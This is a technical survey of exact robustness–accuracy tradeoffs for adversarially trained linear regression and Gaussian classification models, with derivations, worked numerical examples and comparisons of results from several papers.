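# Exact tradeoffs between robustness and accuracy in linear and Gaussian models

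## The two risks and the question left open in 2019

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a model's input, meant to make its output wrong. The best-known cases come from image recognition, where a change to the pixels too faint for a person to notice can turn a correct label into a wrong one. Engineers can train a model to withstand such changes, but it then usually does worse on ordinary inputs. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A network trained in the usual way classified 92.2% of the unaltered test images correctly, but 0% under an attack that moved each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 brightness steps. A second network, trained against that attack, classified 41.9% correctly under it, but only 79.6% of the unaltered images.

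It is hard to tell from an image network how much of that loss was avoidable. Linear models and Gaussian data are simple enough that both kinds of error have formulas, so one can calculate how much was avoidable in those settings.

### Two risks, one small model

The *standard risk* of a model is its expected loss on unperturbed test data. In regression the loss is the squared error. In classification it is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so the risk is the probability of error. The *adversarial risk* (some papers write "robust risk") is the expected loss when an adversary may move each test input by up to ε, the *attack radius*, while the original label stays as it was:

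$$\mathrm{SR}(f)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big],\qquad \mathrm{AR}(f)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|u\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(f(x+u),y)\Big].$$

The maximum is inside the expectation because the adversary sees each example before choosing the perturbation u. The adversary can also leave the example unchanged, so the adversarial risk is never below the standard risk. In *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021), Javanmard and Mehrabi call the difference for classifiers the boundary risk, which is the probability that the model classifies a point correctly but misclassifies some other point within the adversary's reach.

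The size of u depends on the norm. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature. For example, the linear model f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂, with coefficient vector θ = (3, 4), predicts 7 at the test input (1, 1). If the label is 8, the squared error is 1. With an attack radius of 0.5, the best ℓ2 attack subtracts (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5. This lowers the prediction by 2.5 and raises the squared error to 3.5² = 12.25. An ℓ∞ attack of the same radius can subtract 0.5 from both features, which lowers the prediction by 3.5 and raises the squared error to 4.5² = 20.25.

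The *dual norm* ‖θ‖\* is the most that a perturbation of size 1 can change a linear model's output. For the ℓ2 norm it is again the ℓ2 norm (here √(9+16) = 5), and for the ℓ∞ norm it is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute coefficients (here 7). Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, state the general rule:

$$\max_{\|u\|\le\varepsilon}\big(y-\theta^\top(x+u)\big)^2=\big(|y-\theta^\top x|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*\big)^2.$$

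So the adversary adds the same amount, ε‖θ‖\*, to the size of the error for every input. This amount can depend greatly on the norm. A model with 10,000 coefficients of 0.01 each has ℓ2 norm 1 and ℓ1 norm 100, so an ℓ∞ attack moves its output a hundred times as far as an ℓ2 attack of equal radius.

Shrinking the coefficients reduces the damage, which is proportional to ‖θ‖\*, but also makes the model less accurate. Suppose the input (1, 1) has label 8 half the time and label 6 the other half. The model (3, 4) then has standard risk 1 and, against the ℓ2 attack, adversarial risk 12.25. Multiplying its coefficients by 6/7 raises the standard risk to 2 and lowers the adversarial risk to about 10.9. Shrinking them to zero raises both risks to 50. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of pairs of standard and adversarial risk at which neither can go down without the other going up. Among rescaled copies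 of (3, 4), the frontier consists of the risk pairs for factors between 6/7 and 1.

*Adversarial training* fits a model to the worst-case perturbed version of each training example by minimising the training average of the maximum inside AR(f). For a deep network, the training program has to search for an approximate maximum at every step. For a linear model, the rule above gives the maximum without a search, and the function left to minimise is convex in θ, so it has no false minima. The engineer picks the radius used in training, which need not equal the radius of the attack at test time.

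### The construction

The paper by Tsipras and colleagues (ICLR 2019) also contains a theorem about data with two equally likely classes, y = +1 and y = −1. One strong feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak. Each is an independent normal variable with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature gives the right class about 51% of the time. The average of the weak features has mean ηy and standard deviation 1/√d = 0.01, so its sign is right about 99.9% of the time, much better than a strong feature with p = 0.95. Any classifier built for accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features. But an ℓ∞ adversary with radius 2η = 0.06 can subtract 2ηy from every weak feature, which changes the mean of their average from ηy to −ηy. The average is then wrong about 99.9% of the time, even though each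 feature has moved by only 6% of its standard deviation. The strong feature takes the values ±1, so an attack this small cannot change its sign.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no cleverer classifier escapes. If the standard accuracy is at least 1 − a, then the accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack of radius 2η or more is at most

$$a\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

For p = 0.95, the factor p/(1−p) is 19, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy (a = 0.01) can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% standard accuracy can have at most 76%. The paper gives both figures. At 95% standard accuracy, the limit on robust accuracy is also 95%, and the classifier that uses only x₁ reaches it.

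To prove this, let e₁ be the classifier's error rate on clean data when the strong feature and the weak ones point to the same class, and e₂ its error rate when they point to different classes. The strong feature is right with probability p, so the standard error is p·e₁ + (1−p)·e₂. Now suppose the adversary flips the weak features. Where the strong feature was right, the example now looks exactly like a clean example of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. Outputting the original label would be a mistake on that clean example, so the classifier does it at rate e₂. Where the strong feature was wrong, the same reasoning gives e₁. The robust accuracy against this adversary is therefore p·e₂ + (1−p)·e₁, which for p ≥ ½ is at most p/(1−p) times the standard error.

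Examples on which the two kinds of feature disagree make up 5% of the clean data and 95% of the attacked data, which gives the factor of 19. For each point of clean accuracy that a classifier loses by relying on x₁ for these examples, it gains at most 19 points of robust accuracy.

Standard training does not find the robust solution. Tsipras and colleagues showed that when η is at least 4/√d and p is at most 0.975, a support vector machine (a common linear classifier) that minimises the ordinary expected loss has standard accuracy above 99% and robust accuracy below 1%. Minimising the adversarial loss instead produces a classifier that does not use the weak features, and its standard and robust accuracy both equal p.

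### What an existence proof leaves open

The theorem shows that robustness and accuracy can conflict, but it gives much less information about the size of the conflict. Its cap is only an upper limit, and it doesn't cover attacks of radius smaller than 2η. These weaker attacks also do harm. With the numbers above, the averaging classifier's accuracy is about 93% at radius η/2 and falls to 50% at radius η.

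The example also combines a discrete feature, thousands of weak ones and an ℓ∞ adversary, and we can't tell from one distribution which of these matter. Later work found other causes and remedies. Those listed by Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* include class imbalance, which can create a conflict between robustness and accuracy, and low-dimensional structure in the data, which can reduce one.

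The 2019 theorem of Tsipras and colleagues assumes full knowledge of the distribution, so more examples cannot help. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) studies robustness as a question of sample size, and Tsipras and colleagues point out that in that setting, a classifier both robust and accurate can be learned with unlimited data. An engineer who sees accuracy fall after adversarial training cannot tell from the fall alone whether more data would help.

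### Whose label counts

Both the theorem and the definition of adversarial risk measure error against the label of the *original* input, even if the perturbation has changed the true answer. Suppose the model (3, 4) from earlier is exactly the rule that generates the labels, with no noise. The input (1, 1) has label 7, and the model predicts 7. The ℓ2 adversary moves the input to (0.7, 0.6), where the true answer is 4.5. The model correctly predicts 4.5 but incurs a squared error of (7 − 4.5)² = 6.25, so even a perfect model has positive adversarial risk.

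Other definitions avoid this. Diochnos and colleagues, in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018), distinguish three definitions, which compare the prediction at the perturbed input with the true label there, with the model's prediction at the original input, or with the true label of the original input. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) counts only perturbations that preserve the true label, so the true labelling rule has no adversarial perturbations.

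*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) excludes from adversarial risk every perturbation that changes a reference classifier's answer. Its reference is the *Bayes classifier*, which has the lowest possible standard risk for a known distribution. The Bayes classifier then minimises every weighted sum of standard and adversarial risk, so there is no tradeoff between them. This objection applies to the 2019 construction, because flipping all the weak features would nearly always change the Bayes classifier's answer.

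Still, the original-label convention is the right one for many attacks. Tampering with a photograph of a stop sign doesn't change the sign in the street, and a driver needs that sign's label. The convention fits less well when the perturbation alters the object itself. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (Peng and Yang, 2025) scores a regression against the noise-free true function instead of the observed label, which removes the noise from the score but still uses the function's value at the original point. The exact tradeoffs for linear and Gaussian models are defined using the original label.

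Suggala and colleagues also found that the convention causes no conflict between robustness and accuracy if, for almost every input, the Bayes classifier gives the same answer everywhere within distance ε. Gaussian classes violate this condition for every positive ε, because a normal distribution puts some data arbitrarily close to any boundary. A conflict is therefore possible with Gaussian data, though not guaranteed.

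### Two models with exact answers

*Linear regression with Gaussian features* draws x from an isotropic normal distribution (equal variance in every direction) and sets y = θ₀ᵀx + z, where θ₀ is the true model and z is normal noise with variance σ². The error of any linear model θ is then normal with variance σ² + ‖θ − θ₀‖₂², and the adversary adds ε‖θ‖\* to its absolute value. Both risks therefore depend on θ only through its distance from θ₀ and its dual norm, which together determine the whole frontier. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), the gap between clean and perturbed performance vanishes as the dimension grows if the model may fail on a small fixed share of the possible perturbations, but the gap remains against the worst perturbation.

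The *Gaussian mixture* is the counterpart for classification. Class +1 has probability π and class −1 has probability 1 − π, and x is normal with mean μ in class +1 and −μ in class −1. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, proved that for any classifier, including a deep network, some linear classifier does at least as well on both risks against ℓ2 attacks. The search over all classifiers therefore reduces to choosing one threshold on the line through the two means, and the normal distribution function gives both risks at each threshold.

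Outside such models, the results are less precise. Zhang and colleagues derive a tradeoff curve for a much wider family of distributions, but it gives only the rates at which the risks shrink, up to unknown constants.

Exact formulas also let us distinguish two tradeoffs that a drop in test accuracy combines. A *population tradeoff* is a conflict that remains with unlimited data and computation, so it depends only on the distribution, the norm and the radius. An *algorithmic tradeoff* is the set of risk pairs that a particular training method reaches from a finite sample. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, calculate both for the regression model (they call the population version "fundamental"). To trace the algorithmic curve, they hold the test radius fixed and vary the training radius. This curve cannot fall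 below the population frontier, and its distance above the frontier depends largely on the *sampling ratio* κ = n/d, the number of training examples divided by the number of parameters.

### Notation

The letter δ has at least five meanings in these papers, sometimes two in one paper. The symbols below stay fixed from here on.

| Quantity | Symbol | In the papers |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | u | δ in Tsipras and colleagues, Dobriban and colleagues, and Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression* |
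| Attack radius at test time | ε | δ in Ribeiro and colleagues; r in Dohmatob and Scetbon |
| Permitted standard error in the 2019 theorem | a | δ in Tsipras and colleagues |
| Sampling ratio, n/d | κ | δ in Javanmard and colleagues |
| Rate at which the true model's squared coefficients decay | ν | δ in Dohmatob and Scetbon |
| Number of parameters | d | p in Javanmard and colleagues and Dobriban and colleagues |

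Javanmard and colleagues also divide both risks by the number of parameters, which rescales the axes without changing the shape of the curves.

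## Linear regression with unlimited data

With unlimited data, an engineer can recover the true model θ₀ exactly, so any conflict between the two risks comes from the distribution. For linear regression with Gaussian features, one formula determines whether the risks conflict and by how much.

### The adversarial risk of a linear model

Let r = y − θᵀx be the error of the model θ on a test example. The worst perturbation raises the absolute error from |r| to |r| + ε‖θ‖\*, so the adversarial risk is

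$$\mathbb{E}\big(|r|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*\big)^2=\mathbb{E}[r^2]+2\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*\,\mathbb{E}|r|+\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_*^2 .$$

The first term on the right is the standard risk. For the second, r is normal with mean zero and variance SR(θ), because the features and the label noise are normal. The average absolute value of such a variable is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 times its standard deviation, which gives

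$$\mathrm{AR}(\theta)=\mathrm{SR}(\theta)+2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*\sqrt{\mathrm{SR}(\theta)}+\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_*^2 .$$

Javanmard and colleagues proved this for ℓ2 attacks on isotropic features. *Precise Accuracy / Robustness Tradeoffs in Regression* (Dohmatob and Scetbon, 2024) uses it for every norm and every covariance matrix.

The middle term comes from squaring the loss, since a perturbation of fixed size raises the squared loss more on an example where the model already has a larger error.

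The number of features does not appear in the formula. An isotropic input with 10,000 features has a typical length of 100, so a perturbation of length 0.5 is half a percent of the input's length. The example below shows that a perturbation of this size is enough to double the risk of the most accurate model.

### The frontier consists of shrunken true models

Suppose the features are isotropic and the attack uses the ℓ2 norm. The standard risk is then σ² + ‖θ − θ₀‖², so it depends only on the distance from θ to θ₀. Among all models at a given distance from θ₀, the one with the smallest norm has the lowest adversarial risk, and it lies on the line from θ₀ to the origin. Every model on the Pareto frontier is therefore cθ₀ for some c between 0 and 1.

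To find c, Javanmard and colleagues minimise w·SR + AR for a weight w ≥ 0. Setting the gradient to zero and collecting terms gives θ₀ − θ = γθ, so θ = θ₀/(1+γ), where γ solves

$$\gamma=\frac{\varepsilon^2+\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\varepsilon A}{1+w+\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\varepsilon/A},\qquad A=\frac{\sqrt{(1+\gamma)^2\sigma^2+\gamma^2\|\theta_0\|^2}}{\|\theta_0\|}.$$

The quantity A is the ratio √SR/‖θ‖ for the model θ₀/(1+γ). Since γ and A depend on each other, the solution is a fixed point, which can be computed numerically. Setting the weight w to 0 gives the most robust model. As w grows, γ falls towards zero and the model approaches θ₀.

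When ‖θ₀‖ = σ = 1 and ε = 0.5, setting w = 0 in the equations gives γ ≈ 0.93 and A ≈ 2.15, so the most robust model is about 0.52·θ₀. Setting w = 1 gives a model of about 0.74·θ₀.

| Model | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| θ₀ (true model) | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.9·θ₀ | 1.01 | 1.93 |
| 0.74·θ₀ | 1.07 | 1.81 |
| 0.52·θ₀ (most robust) | 1.23 | 1.76 |
| 0.25·θ₀ | 1.56 | 1.83 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

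The true model's adversarial risk is 1 + 0.80 + 0.25 = 2.05. The zero model predicts 0 for every input, so perturbations don't affect it, and its standard and adversarial risks are both σ² + ‖θ₀‖² = 2. So the most accurate model is less robust than the zero model. In this example, that is true at every radius above about 0.48.

The frontier ends at 0.52·θ₀, because shrinking further raises both risks. The tradeoff gets worse as the model shrinks. Going from θ₀ to 0.9·θ₀ raises the standard risk by 0.01 and lowers the adversarial risk by more than 0.11, while going from 0.74·θ₀ to 0.52·θ₀ raises the standard risk by 0.16 and lowers the adversarial risk by less than 0.06. An engineer who cares about both risks should probably shrink the model somewhat, but has little reason to use the most robust one.

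With unlimited data, adversarial training at the test radius gives 0.52·θ₀, and training at smaller radii gives the other points on the frontier. With a finite sample, adversarial training generally gives worse pairs of standard and adversarial risk.

### Any label noise creates a conflict

Whether a weak attack causes a conflict depends on the label noise. One can derive this from the risk formula by shrinking the true model slightly, to (1 − t)θ₀. The standard risk becomes σ² + t²‖θ₀‖², and the model's length falls by t‖θ₀‖.

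If there is noise, √SR stays at σ to first order in t. As t increases from zero, the adversarial risk therefore changes at the rate

$$-2\varepsilon\|\theta_0\|\Big(\varepsilon\|\theta_0\|+\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sigma\Big),$$

which is negative for every ε > 0. A small amount of shrinkage always makes the model more robust, and it always makes it less accurate. So the two risks conflict at every attack radius.

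Without noise, √SR equals t‖θ₀‖, which is no longer negligible. The rate of change becomes

$$2\varepsilon\|\theta_0\|^2\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}-\varepsilon\Big),$$

which is positive as long as ε is below √(2/π) ≈ 0.80. Because the adversarial risk is convex in θ, the true model then minimises it, and it also has a standard risk of zero. There is no tradeoff up to this radius. (The true model's adversarial risk is still ε²‖θ₀‖², because the score uses the label of the original input.)

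The difference arises because a small extra error hardly changes the average size of the errors when noise already makes them about σ, whereas without noise the model makes no errors before shrinkage. Even slight shrinkage then raises the average absolute error above zero, and the adversary amplifies it.

The noiseless result agrees with a theorem in *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression* (Xing, Zhang and Cheng, 2020), which measures the error against the noise-free label θ₀ᵀx. For isotropic features, the true model θ₀ is the most robust when ε is at most √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, and the zero model is the most robust when ε is at least √(π/2) ≈ 1.25. Between these thresholds, the most robust model is a shrunken θ₀. At ε = 1, for example, it is ½θ₀, with an adversarial risk of 0.90‖θ₀‖², while the true model and the zero model both have a risk of ‖θ₀‖².

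Xing and colleagues remark that the risk has similar properties when the labels include normal noise. This is not right for the lower threshold, which drops from 0.80 to zero as soon as σ is positive. The upper threshold changes smoothly. By the same kind of derivation, it becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\cdot\frac{\|\theta_0\|}{\sqrt{\|\theta_0\|^2+\sigma^2}} .$$

Still, robustness and accuracy conflict only slightly when the noise is small. With ‖θ₀‖ = 1, ε = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, the most robust model is about 0.93·θ₀. Compared with θ₀, it lowers the adversarial risk from 0.340 to 0.322 and raises the standard risk from 0.010 to 0.015. At σ = 1 the factor falls to 0.52, as shown in the table, and above about σ = 2.3 the zero model is the most robust.

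### Features with unequal variance

Real features rarely have equal variance. Let Σ be their covariance matrix and write ‖v‖²_Σ for vᵀΣv, the variance of vᵀx. The standard risk becomes σ² + ‖θ − θ₀‖²_Σ, and the formula for the adversarial risk stays the same. The most robust model is no longer a plain rescaling of θ₀, though. Xing and colleagues showed that for ℓ2 attacks, measured against noise-free labels, it is

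$$(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\Sigma\,\theta_0$$

for some λ between zero and infinity. This is the model that ridge regression, a standard method which penalises large coefficients, would find with unlimited data.

If the features are uncorrelated, ridge regression multiplies the coefficient of a feature with variance v by v/(v+λ). With λ = 0.25, a feature of variance 1 keeps 80% of its coefficient and a feature of variance 0.01 keeps about 4%. The second feature hardly varies, so it contributes little to the predictions. But the adversary can move it as far as any other feature, so a large coefficient on it reduces robustness a lot and improves accuracy only a little.

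Such features can also make the true model much less robust relative to the alternatives. For general Σ, the lower noiseless threshold of Xing and colleagues is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\cdot\frac{\|\theta_0\|_2}{\|\theta_0\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}} .$$

For two features with variances 1 and 0.01 and a coefficient of 1 on each, the lower threshold is about 0.11, down from 0.80 when both variances are 1. The upper threshold is about 1.25 in both cases.

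### Other norms, up to a constant factor

For a general norm, minimising the adversarial risk exactly is hard. Dohmatob and Scetbon drop the middle term of the formula and minimise the simpler sum SR + ε²‖θ‖\*². Since 2ab ≤ a² + b², the missing term is at most 0.80 times this sum, so the true adversarial risk is between 1 and 1.80 times the simpler one. The minimiser is a regularised version of the true model,

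$$\theta_{\mathrm{reg}}(\lambda)=\arg\min_\theta\;\|\theta-\theta_0\|_\Sigma^2+\lambda\|\theta\|_*^2\qquad\text{with }\lambda=\varepsilon^2,$$

and its adversarial risk is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. For ℓ2 attacks this is again ridge regression, but with an explicit penalty, whereas Xing and colleagues have to solve an equation for λ. In the example with ‖θ₀‖ = σ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the rule gives 0.8·θ₀, whose adversarial risk of 1.85 is 5% above the optimum.

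Dohmatob and Scetbon then consider how robust an accurate model can be. Suppose a model's standard risk may exceed σ² by at most τ²‖θ₀‖²_Σ, where τ is a tolerance between 0 and 1. They call the smallest tolerance that allows θ_reg(ε²) the "free lunch" threshold. At or above this threshold, some allowed model is as robust as any linear model, up to a constant factor. Below it, θ_reg(λ) is near-optimal when λ is less than ε² and set so that the model's excess risk equals the limit.

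For ℓ2 attacks on features of variance 1, the threshold is ε²/(1+ε²), and below it the right penalty is λ = τ/(1−τ). The paper gives both expressions in a table for features of variance 1/d, but by its definitions they should be dε²/(1+dε²) and τ/(d(1−τ)) there. The slip appears in both the 2023 preprint and the ICML version.

Results up to a constant factor are much coarser than the exact frontier. In the worked example, the true model's adversarial risk of 2.05 is only 1.16 times the optimum of 1.76, so by this standard the true model is optimally robust and there is no tradeoff. "Free lunch" here means that the most accurate model's adversarial risk is at most a constant multiple of the optimum, which can be true even though label noise creates a conflict at every radius. The coarser theory is useful for detecting conflicts that grow without limit as the dimension increases.

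### When the true model is too long

Such conflicts arise when the length of the true model grows with the number of features. Dohmatob and Scetbon study ℓ2 attacks on data in which the variance along the k-th principal direction falls like k^(−β), with β > 1, and the squared coefficient of the true model along that direction falls like k^(−ν). The squared length of θ₀ is the sum of these squared coefficients, and its behaviour changes at ν = 1. With q = (1−ν)/β, and up to constant factors, the results for small ε and for tolerances below the threshold are:

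| Decay exponent | Squared length of θ₀ | Lowest adversarial risk | Lowest adversarial risk with tolerance τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ ν < 1 | d^(1−ν) | σ² + ε^(2−2q) | σ² + τ² + ε²·τ^(−2q/(1−q)) |
| ν = 1 | log d | σ² + ε²·log(1/ε) | σ² + τ² + ε²·log(1/τ) |
| ν > 1 | bounded | σ² + ε² | σ² + τ² + ε² |

These risks follow from the definitions, but the free-lunch thresholds also listed in the preprint's table do not. For ν < 1, the definition gives ε^(1−q), while the table has its square.

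For ν > 1, making the tolerance smaller reduces robustness by at most a constant factor, and the true model is near-optimal. For ν ≤ 1, the last column grows without limit as τ goes to zero, so a sufficiently accurate model cannot be robust.

The effect can be very large. One example has a million uncorrelated features with variances 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, true coefficients all equal to 1 (so β = 2 and ν = 0), and no noise. A typical input has a length of about 1.3, so an attack with ε = 0.01 changes it by less than 1%. The true model has a standard risk of zero, but its coefficient vector has a squared length of a million, so its adversarial risk is 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100. The zero model's risk is 1.64. The regularised model with λ = ε² keeps most of the first hundred coefficients and almost none of the later ones, and it has a standard risk of 0.008 and an adversarial risk of about 0.03.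 Compared with the true model, it gives up less than 1% of the predictable variance and reduces adversarial risk by a factor of more than 3,000.

Dohmatob and Scetbon also checked the transition in simulations with 10,000 features. As the sample grew, the adversarial risk of ordinary least squares approached that of the true model. The true model's risk was close to the optimum for ν > 1 and far above it for ν ≤ 1.

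The radius at which the true model stops being optimal depends on the attack norm. Suppose the features are isotropic and the k-th coefficient is 1/k. The ℓ2 norm of θ₀ then stays below 1.3 however many features there are, and without noise the true model is optimal against ℓ2 attacks up to radius 0.80. The ℓ1 norm, which determines the damage from ℓ∞ attacks, grows like log d. With a million features it is about 14.4, so under an ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.07 the true model has an adversarial risk of about 1.01. Keeping only the first 40 coefficients reduces this to about 0.19. Dohmatob and Scetbon proved that with ε proportional to 1/log d, the true model's adversarial risk stays bounded away from zero as d grows, while the lowest possible risk goes to σ².

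### Withstanding most perturbations

All these results concern the worst allowed perturbation, which for a linear model and an ℓ2 attack points along θ. In high dimensions, almost no random perturbation comes close to that direction. Robey, Chamon and colleagues therefore study a weaker requirement in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022; also a chapter of the thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*). They draw the perturbation u uniformly from the ℓ2 ball of radius ε and ignore the worst fraction ρ of the draws. The loss on an example is then the smallest number that the ordinary loss exceeds with probability at most ρ. Averaging this loss over the data gives the probabilistically robust risk, PR.

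For isotropic linear regression, they proved that the best achievable value satisfies

$$\min_\theta \mathrm{PR}(\theta;\rho)-\mathrm{SR}(\theta_0)=O\big(1/\sqrt d\big)\qquad\text{for every fixed }\rho>0,$$

while for ρ = 0 the gap does not vanish as d grows. The reason is that a random perturbation changes the prediction by θᵀu, which is approximately normal with standard deviation ε‖θ‖/√d, whereas the worst one changes it by the full ε‖θ‖. In the worked example with 10,000 features and ρ = 0.01, the relevant change is about 0.012 instead of 0.5. The true model's risk is then about 1.02, compared with 2.05 against the worst perturbation. With 100 features it is about 1.2.

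This depends on ε staying fixed as the dimension grows. If ε grows like √d, so that the perturbation remains a fixed fraction of the input's length, neither θᵀu nor the gap shrinks.

Robey and colleagues found the same behaviour for classifying two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and equal variance in every direction. For ε below ‖μ‖ and ρ between 0 and ½, the best linear classifier is the Bayes classifier for a problem in which both means are shifted towards the origin by a distance v. When ρ = 0, v equals ε. For any fixed positive ρ, v shrinks like ε/√d, so the gap to the lowest possible standard risk is again of order 1/√d.

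The weaker requirement covers random perturbations but offers little protection against an attacker, who will search for the perturbations it doesn't cover. In Robey and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, their network classified 93.8% of the unaltered images correctly, close to the 94.4% of ordinary training. For 88.6% of the images, it was right on at least 99% of random perturbations of up to 8 brightness steps per pixel. No competing method achieved this for more than 83% of the images. Under a deliberate attack of the same size, the network's accuracy was 0.7%, while the best adversarially trained network in the comparison reached 50%.

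## Gaussian classification with unlimited data

In regression, a model can become more robust by shrinking its coefficients. A linear classifier outputs only the sign of wᵀx − c, so shrinking w and c by the same factor changes none of its labels. It can become more robust only by changing its threshold c or the direction of w. Class imbalance moves the best threshold, while the attack norm and the variances of the features can change the best direction.

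### The best classifier against ℓ2 attacks

In the Gaussian mixture with means ±μ, suppose that both classes have variance 1 in every direction and that class +1 has probability π. The Bayes classifier is then sign(μᵀx − q/2), where q = ln((1−π)/π) measures the imbalance. For ℓ2 attacks with ε < ‖μ‖, Dobriban and colleagues proved that the lowest adversarial risk belongs to

$$\hat y(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\big(1-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{\|\mu\|}\big)\,\mu^\top x-\tfrac q2\Big).$$

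This classifier is the Bayes classifier for a mixture whose means are each moved ε closer to the origin, and its adversarial risk on the original mixture equals its standard risk on the shifted one. Once ε reaches ‖μ‖, the adversary can move both means to the origin, and no classifier has lower adversarial risk than always predicting the larger class.

The proof starts with an arbitrary classifier that outputs +1 on a region S₊ and −1 on a region S₋. The adversary succeeds on an example of class +1 if the example lies in S₋ or within ε of it, so the adversarial error on this class is the probability of S₋ expanded by ε in every direction. Among all regions with a given probability under an isotropic normal distribution, half-spaces (everything on one side of a flat boundary) gain the least probability from this expansion. The proof therefore replaces S₋ with a half-space H₋ of the form μᵀx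 ≤ a that has the same probability under class +1. Similarly, it replaces S₊ with a half-space H₊ of the form μᵀx ≥ b that has the same probability under class −1. These replacements leave the standard error rates unchanged and do not increase the adversarial error rates.

These two half-spaces leave no gap between them, so the new classifier always has an output. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result about statistical tests, which implies that of all regions as probable as H₋ under class +1, H₋ is the most probable under class −1. Under class −1, H₋ is therefore at least as probable as S₋, and H₊ is exactly as probable as S₊. The probabilities of H₋ and H₊ under class −1 thus add up to at least 1, so the half-spaces meet or overlap. Trimming any overlap gives a linear classifier that is no worse than the original on either risk.

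Only the threshold is left to choose, and only the position of x along the line through the two means matters. The adversary's best attack moves every example of class +1 down this line by ε and every example of class −1 up by ε. The adversarial risk at a threshold c is therefore the standard risk for means ±(‖μ‖ − ε), and the usual formula gives the best threshold, q/(2(‖μ‖ − ε)).

The half-spaces in this proof do not depend on ε, so the same linear classifier does at least as well as the original at every radius. No classifier can therefore achieve a better tradeoff between robustness and accuracy than the linear classifiers obtained by varying the threshold.

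### What imbalance costs

If the classes are equally common, q is zero and the best threshold is zero at every radius ε, so there is no tradeoff. The Bayes classifier can still be vulnerable to perturbations. With ‖μ‖ = 1 and ε = 0.5, its standard risk is 0.159 and its adversarial risk is 0.309, but no other classifier has a lower value of either.

Now let class +1 make up only 20% of the data. The thresholds below are positions on the line through the means.

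| Classifier | Standard risk | Adversarial risk | Unperturbed minority examples it finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.69 (Bayes) | 0.112 | 0.208 | 62% |
| Threshold 1.00 | 0.118 | 0.192 | 50% |
| Threshold 1.39 (most robust) | 0.137 | 0.186 | 35% |
| Always guess the majority | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0% |

Under attack, the Bayes classifier does worse than always guessing the majority. The most robust classifier does better, but mostly by sacrificing accuracy on the minority. It misses 65% of unperturbed minority examples, up from 38%, while its error rate on the majority falls from 4.5% to 0.9%. It behaves like a Bayes classifier built for odds of 16 to 1, when the true odds are 4 to 1. As in regression, the early steps along the frontier gain the most robustness per unit of accuracy lost. A threshold of 1.00 gives three quarters of the possible gain in robustness for a quarter of the loss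 in accuracy.

Class imbalance normally makes classification easier. The Bayes classifier's standard risk is 0.159 for balanced classes and 0.112 with a 20% minority. But imbalance can raise the standard risk of the most robust classifier. At ε = 0.75, that risk is 0.159 for balanced classes and 0.192 with a 20% minority. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban, 2021) works out when this reversal occurs. In the present example, the robust classifier's standard risk has a local minimum at perfect balance once ε exceeds ‖μ‖/2.

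### Attacks that change the direction

Balanced classes can also have a tradeoff if the attack is not ℓ2 or the features have unequal variances. Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) found the best robust classifier for balanced classes with any covariance matrix Σ, using optimal transport, the mathematics of the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) restates the result in a simpler form that covers every norm.

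Suppose the adversary moves every example of class +1 by −z and every example of class −1 by +z, for one fixed z within its reach. The data are then a Gaussian mixture with means ±(μ − z), and no classifier can beat the Bayes classifier of that mixture. The adversary does the most harm by bringing the means as close together as it can, measured in standard deviations:

$$z^*=\arg\min_{\|z\|\le\varepsilon}(\mu-z)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mu-z),\qquad w=\Sigma^{-1}(\mu-z^*).$$

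No attack tailored to individual examples is stronger against the classifier with direction w than this uniform shift, so w is optimal under attack. The Bayes direction is Σ⁻¹μ, and robustness and accuracy conflict whenever w points in a different direction.

For an ℓ∞ attack on uncorrelated features, z\* moves each feature's mean towards zero by ε, or all the way to zero if the mean is smaller than ε in absolute value. With equal variances, w is the resulting vector, called the *soft-thresholded* mean. This is why the weak features in the 2019 construction of Tsipras and colleagues lose their weight. Dobriban and colleagues proved that the soft-thresholded direction is also optimal among linear classifiers when the classes are imbalanced. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues extended the general formula to imbalanced classes, and by the shifting argument, nonlinear classifiers do no better there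 either.

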